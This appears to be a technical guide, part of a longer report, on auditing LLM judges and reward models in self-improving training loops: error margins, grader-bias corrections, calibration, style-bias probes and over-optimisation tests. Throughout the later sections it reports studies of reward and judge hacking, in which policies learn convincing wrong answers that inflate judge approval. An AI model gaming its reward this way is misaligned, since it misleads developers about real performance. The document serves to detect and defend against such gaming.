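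The sampling error is larger than many people expect. For an agreement rate p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). With 66% agreement on 200 pairs, that is

1.96 · √(0.66 · 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 59% and 73%. Halving the margin takes 800 pairs. A fall from 70% to 62% between two rounds, each with 200 pairs, could still be chance.

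Leaving out ties, as Chu and colleagues did in their audit of J-Zero, can make the labels look better than they are. If 60 of 200 pairs are ties and the grader agrees with 92 of the other 140 labels, agreement is 66% without the ties and 61% if each tie counts as half an agreement. Reporting both figures is best.

The grader makes mistakes too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction. Let q₁ be the share of correct labels that the grader agrees with and q₀ the share of wrong labels that it disagrees with. The estimated label accuracy is then

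(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If both shares are 80%, a measured agreement of 66% implies a label accuracy of 77%. The margin of error grows from 6.6 to 11 percentage points, and uncertainty about the two shares would widen it further.

A grader that shares the loop's bias is more dangerous. Suppose the chosen responses are usually longer and the grader also favors length, so it agrees with 95% of the correct labels but disagrees with only half of the wrong ones. The same 66% agreement then implies a label accuracy of 36%.

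Developers can estimate q₀ and q₁ from a set of human-labelled pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this set is small and can be biased when the set does not resemble the responses under test. People also make labelling errors. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the correction can account for known human error rates, provided human and model errors are independent given the right answer. This condition fails if the same features mislead both people and the model.

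An agreement rate is bad if its range includes 50% or if it keeps falling from round to round. If the rate is well below 50%, as it was for J-Zero's first decomposition pairs, training on the labels makes the judge prefer worse responses.

### Accuracy by type of pair

The next step is to test the judge itself, first on human-labelled pairs it has never seen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of 1,865 prompts, most of them new requests from real users. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. An overall average can hide large differences between categories. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge from which J-Zero starts had the highest average, 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on one letter of the alphabet.

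The special category tests ties, where a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several equally good answers. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If it scores "red" 3.1, "green" 2.4 and "brown" 2.0, the order is correct, but a policy gains 0.7 by switching from green to red and only 0.4 by switching from brown to green. This test suits self-generated pairs because they are often close in quality.

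A judge that scores well on a public benchmark can still produce a weak policy. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores closely tracked best-of-N results, but that in reinforcement learning a high-scoring judge could give a much weaker policy if the judge and the policy model came from different lines of development. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three tests of personal preferences with how the same models ranked in use. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation with best-of-N results was 0.26 for the paper's own test and 0.09 for the other two. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend measures that match the judge's intended use.

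The judge should therefore also be tested on fresh on-policy pairs, labelled by people after each large change in the policy. With 100 pairs and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 points, so this test can detect a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one. If accuracy holds steady on the old human pairs but falls towards 50% on the fresh ones, the policy's responses have moved outside what the judge learned to compare. A fall on the old pairs alone, as in West-of-N, is harder to interpret without fresh human labels, because the judge may have adapted to the new responses or drifted.

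When pairs are labelled by construction, developers can also run the source-recognition test suggested for J-Zero on the pairs the audit found mislabelled.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Developers can test whether a judge rewards length or polish for its own sake by rewriting a response so that only that feature changes, then comparing the two scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features, with 100 questions for each: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a difference in score. Three people also compared the two versions.

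The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork preference data, and three general-purpose models used as evaluators. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models conflicted with it more than 50% of the time on both jargon and vagueness. The evaluators preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

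The test has to compare the judge's choices with people's, because a strong preference for a feature is not always a fault. The reward models picked the response with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

Small imbalances in the training data seem to be one cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

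The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why a slight imbalance has a visible effect. If the response with more jargon is preferred in 54.4% of training pairs, a judge that looks only at jargon minimizes the loss by scoring that response ln(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.18 higher. This margin is small compared with a real difference in quality, but it decides the ranking when the two responses are otherwise equal, as they nearly are in this test. The share of wins therefore shows the direction of a bias but not its size. Developers should also record the average change in score, because a policy can raise its reward more by exploiting a feature worth 2 points than one worth 0.18.

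Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and added it to the rejected one. Fine-tuning the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, lowered the average rate at which they disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not been favouring either feature more than people did. Developers should therefore correct only the features that the judge overrates. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the benchmark would not have revealed the biases or their repair.

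### Predicted and observed preferences

A judge can rank responses well and still be far too confident. To check for this, developers take pairs that people have labelled and compute σ(margin), the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. They sort the pairs into bins by this probability. For each bin, they plot the average prediction against the share of pairs in which people chose the higher-scoring response.

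| Predicted range | Pairs | Average prediction | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 80 | 60% | 55% |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 67% |
| 90–100% | 60 | 96% | 83% |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs. In this invented example it is 0.4 · 5 + 0.3 · 13 + 0.3 · 13 = 9.8 points. The judge is overconfident, but the observed rates rise with the predictions, so halving every score is an easy fix. It changes the predictions to 55%, 67% and 83% without changing the ranking. If people agreed with the judge equally often in all three bins, no rescaling would help, because large margins would carry no more information than small ones.

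*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration error of the reward models on RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and off-topic answers and weakest for maths and precise instructions, where one small slip can make a whole response wrong. A judge that scores several kinds of task needs a separate calibration plot for each.

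Good calibration shows that the judge predicts people's choices, but the responses people choose may not be the ones that benefit them most. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites an earlier proof that when preferences depend on something the judge cannot observe, such as who is asking, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. If 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% find it useless, A still ranks first.

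### The spread of the scores

Developers score a fixed set of responses after each update to track the scale. If people have labelled these responses, developers can also use them to detect false confidence. Larger margins mean the judge has become more confident, and that added confidence is unwarranted if its accuracy has stayed the same.

Suppose a judge is right on 72% of human pairs and scores the two responses in every pair 1.2 apart. Several rounds of self-labelling double this margin to 2.4 without changing any rankings. The judge's loss on the human labels rises from 0.60 to 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 of a judge that scores all responses equally. Its loss on its own labels falls from 0.26 to 0.09, so that loss alone would make the judge seem to be improving.

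The judge's scores for the current policy's responses need to be recorded separately. A high average with hardly any spread is a bad sign, because the judge is then no longer separating good responses from bad ones. In Cooper, the frozen judge gave average scores near 1 just as the policy's accuracy was falling.

### Best-of-N and over-optimisation

Best-of-N sampling shows the effect of selecting strongly for the judge's scores, without having to train a policy. The developers sample, say, 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and let the judge pick the best of the first one, two, four, eight and 16. An evaluator independent of the judge then grades the picks. The judge's own score for its pick can't fall as N grows, so the developers check whether the independent grade rises too.

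*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports such a test on 120 programming problems. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without seeing a solution. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. When the judge chose among 16, the difference grew to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

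In that extreme case, selection brought almost no benefit at any N. More often, quality improves for a while before it stalls or declines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this as the usual course of training against a fixed reward model. To measure it cheaply, researchers use a large gold model both to label the pairs that train a smaller judge and later to grade the policy.

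*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used this design to test whether retraining the judge solves the problem. The judges had 70 or 160 million parameters, the policy 410 million and the gold model 7 billion. The judges were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs, a new judge trained on them, and the policy trained against that judge for 6,000 steps.

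In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. Later rounds avoided the collapse, and the gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of scores, they found that the judge and the gold model began to diverge again as the policy moved far from the starting policy, which the averages did not fully show.

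The best results came from training each judge on the pairs from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after over-optimising. At the smaller size, averaging several judges did no better than using the newest one, but it helped more at the larger size.

These experiments are the closest match to a loop that keeps updating a Bradley–Terry judge. The important difference is that the gold model supplied fresh outside labels in every round, and a self-labelling loop has none.

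### Questions with hidden answers

The last check uses prompts with known answers that never enter the loop. The answers must not be used to train the judge or the policy, to write any prompt, or to choose a checkpoint. *S³Gym* (2026), a set of seven text-based games for testing self-improvement, follows a similar rule. The model estimates the reward for each of its moves without seeing the true rewards, and the benchmark compares the two afterwards.

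Zhou's main experiment, published in July 2026, used such a set. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions, then judged each answer right or wrong without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 test questions with the true answers. The policy had to reply in a short format that discouraged reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to study.

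The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the policy's accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow, so the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

The size of this gap has a simple limit. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f, and subtracting a gives

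gap = (1 − a)f − a·r ≤ 1 − a.

The limit holds simply because no pass rate can exceed 100%, but it is still a useful guide to where the risk is. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was 9. The risk is therefore highest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are the tasks that a loop with a Challenger selects for.

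Other judges provided little protection. Llama and Gemma models, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. A grader from another model family can therefore miss many of the same errors as the judge, which is a good reason to include people or known answers in every audit.

Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's. On a subset of 128 questions, a judge told to recompute the solution and reject it when in doubt still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, while a judge that had to commit to an answer first accepted 1.2% of them. A stricter version solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. When this version supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three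 runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

Having the judge commit to its own answer before grading works only if the judge can solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of the maths questions, but committing first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse on the programming problems. The method also needs a final answer to compare, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a poem.

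A single run without inflation is weak evidence of safety. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five runs with identical settings.

### Judge ability and the gap to the policy

Some researchers expect a judge to fail fastest when it has little advantage over the policy, but it may be that only the judge's own ability matters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) compared these explanations by using GRPO without a KL penalty to train two small Qwen2.5 policies against frozen judges of several sizes and families. The judges answered yes or no to whether a maths solution was correct.

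Wang measured failure as the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible rise. If a judge first accepts 28% of wrong answers and later 76%, the rise is 48 points out of a possible 72, or 0.67. The table gives the training step at which this fraction reached 0.3 and the fraction's average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | 0.5B policy: step | 0.5B policy: later level | 1.5B policy: step | 1.5B policy: later level |
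|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 0.98 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 0.82 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 0.37 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 0.83 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 1B | 13 | 0.99 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | – | – | 18 | 0.98 |

Before training, Wang measured how often each judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one (AUC). Judges with a higher AUC ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 37%, 67% and 85% of wrong answers.

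The evidence on pace is weaker. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge is six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one is five times the size of the larger policy. If the gap between judge and policy set the pace, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the other, yet it reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner. A second planned comparison supported the same conclusion, so the judge's own ability seems the better explanation. But with only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically, and the one judge smaller than its policy solved problems about as well as that policy did.

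The policy's average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any of the 12 combinations. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge limited that policy's gains. The smaller policy gained little from either reward.

### What carries over to a Bradley–Terry judge

Zhou and Wang both used prompted judges, which are language models instructed to assess an answer. Neither trained a judge with the Bradley–Terry loss or updated one as the policy changed, so their figures can't be used to predict how fast or how badly such a judge would fail. Updating the judge could correct its errors if the labels come from another source, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, or reinforce them if the judge labels its own pairs.

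The method of measurement still works, with one change. The level of a Bradley–Terry judge's scores is arbitrary, so there is no natural pass mark. Instead of a pass rate, developers can measure how often the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one when the current policy wrote both to the same hidden question. If this share falls from 85% to 60% while the judge's average score for the policy's answers keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting the judge's errors.

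Zhou's remedy of writing an answer before scoring one applies only indirectly, because a judge with a scalar head cannot write. A generative judge that labels the scalar judge's training pairs can still use it. Wang's results suggest testing a judge on the policy's own responses before training starts, rather than relying on its size or leaderboard rank.

### Symptoms, causes and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
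|---|---|---|
| An outside grader agrees with about half the labels or fewer | The method assumed to give better responses does not, or the responses are nearly equal | Stop training on that type of pair until its labels improve |
| The judge agrees with far more of the loop's labels than are correct | It recognises the source of a response | Use each source on both the chosen and the rejected side |
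| Accuracy holds on old human pairs but falls on fresh ones | The policy now writes responses unlike those in the judge's training data | Get outside labels for fresh responses and refit on the pairs from all rounds |
| Accuracy falls on old human pairs but not on fresh ones | The judge is losing earlier knowledge | Mix more of the old human pairs into each update |
| The judge likes a style much more than people do | The style was more common among chosen responses | Add pairs in which the rejected response has that style, then retest the other styles |
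| Predictions are too extreme but rise with people's choices | The margins are too wide | Divide all scores by a constant fitted on human pairs |
| Margins grow but accuracy does not | The judge is training on its own rankings | Pause self-labelled updates and restore the old scale |
| The judge's best-of-N picks score higher, but an outside evaluator sees no gain | Over-optimisation | Stop policy training earlier and get outside labels for the top-scoring responses |
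| The judge's scores rise while accuracy on hidden questions stays flat | The judge rewards convincing wrong answers | Return to an earlier policy and relabel with known answers or a judge that solves the problem first |
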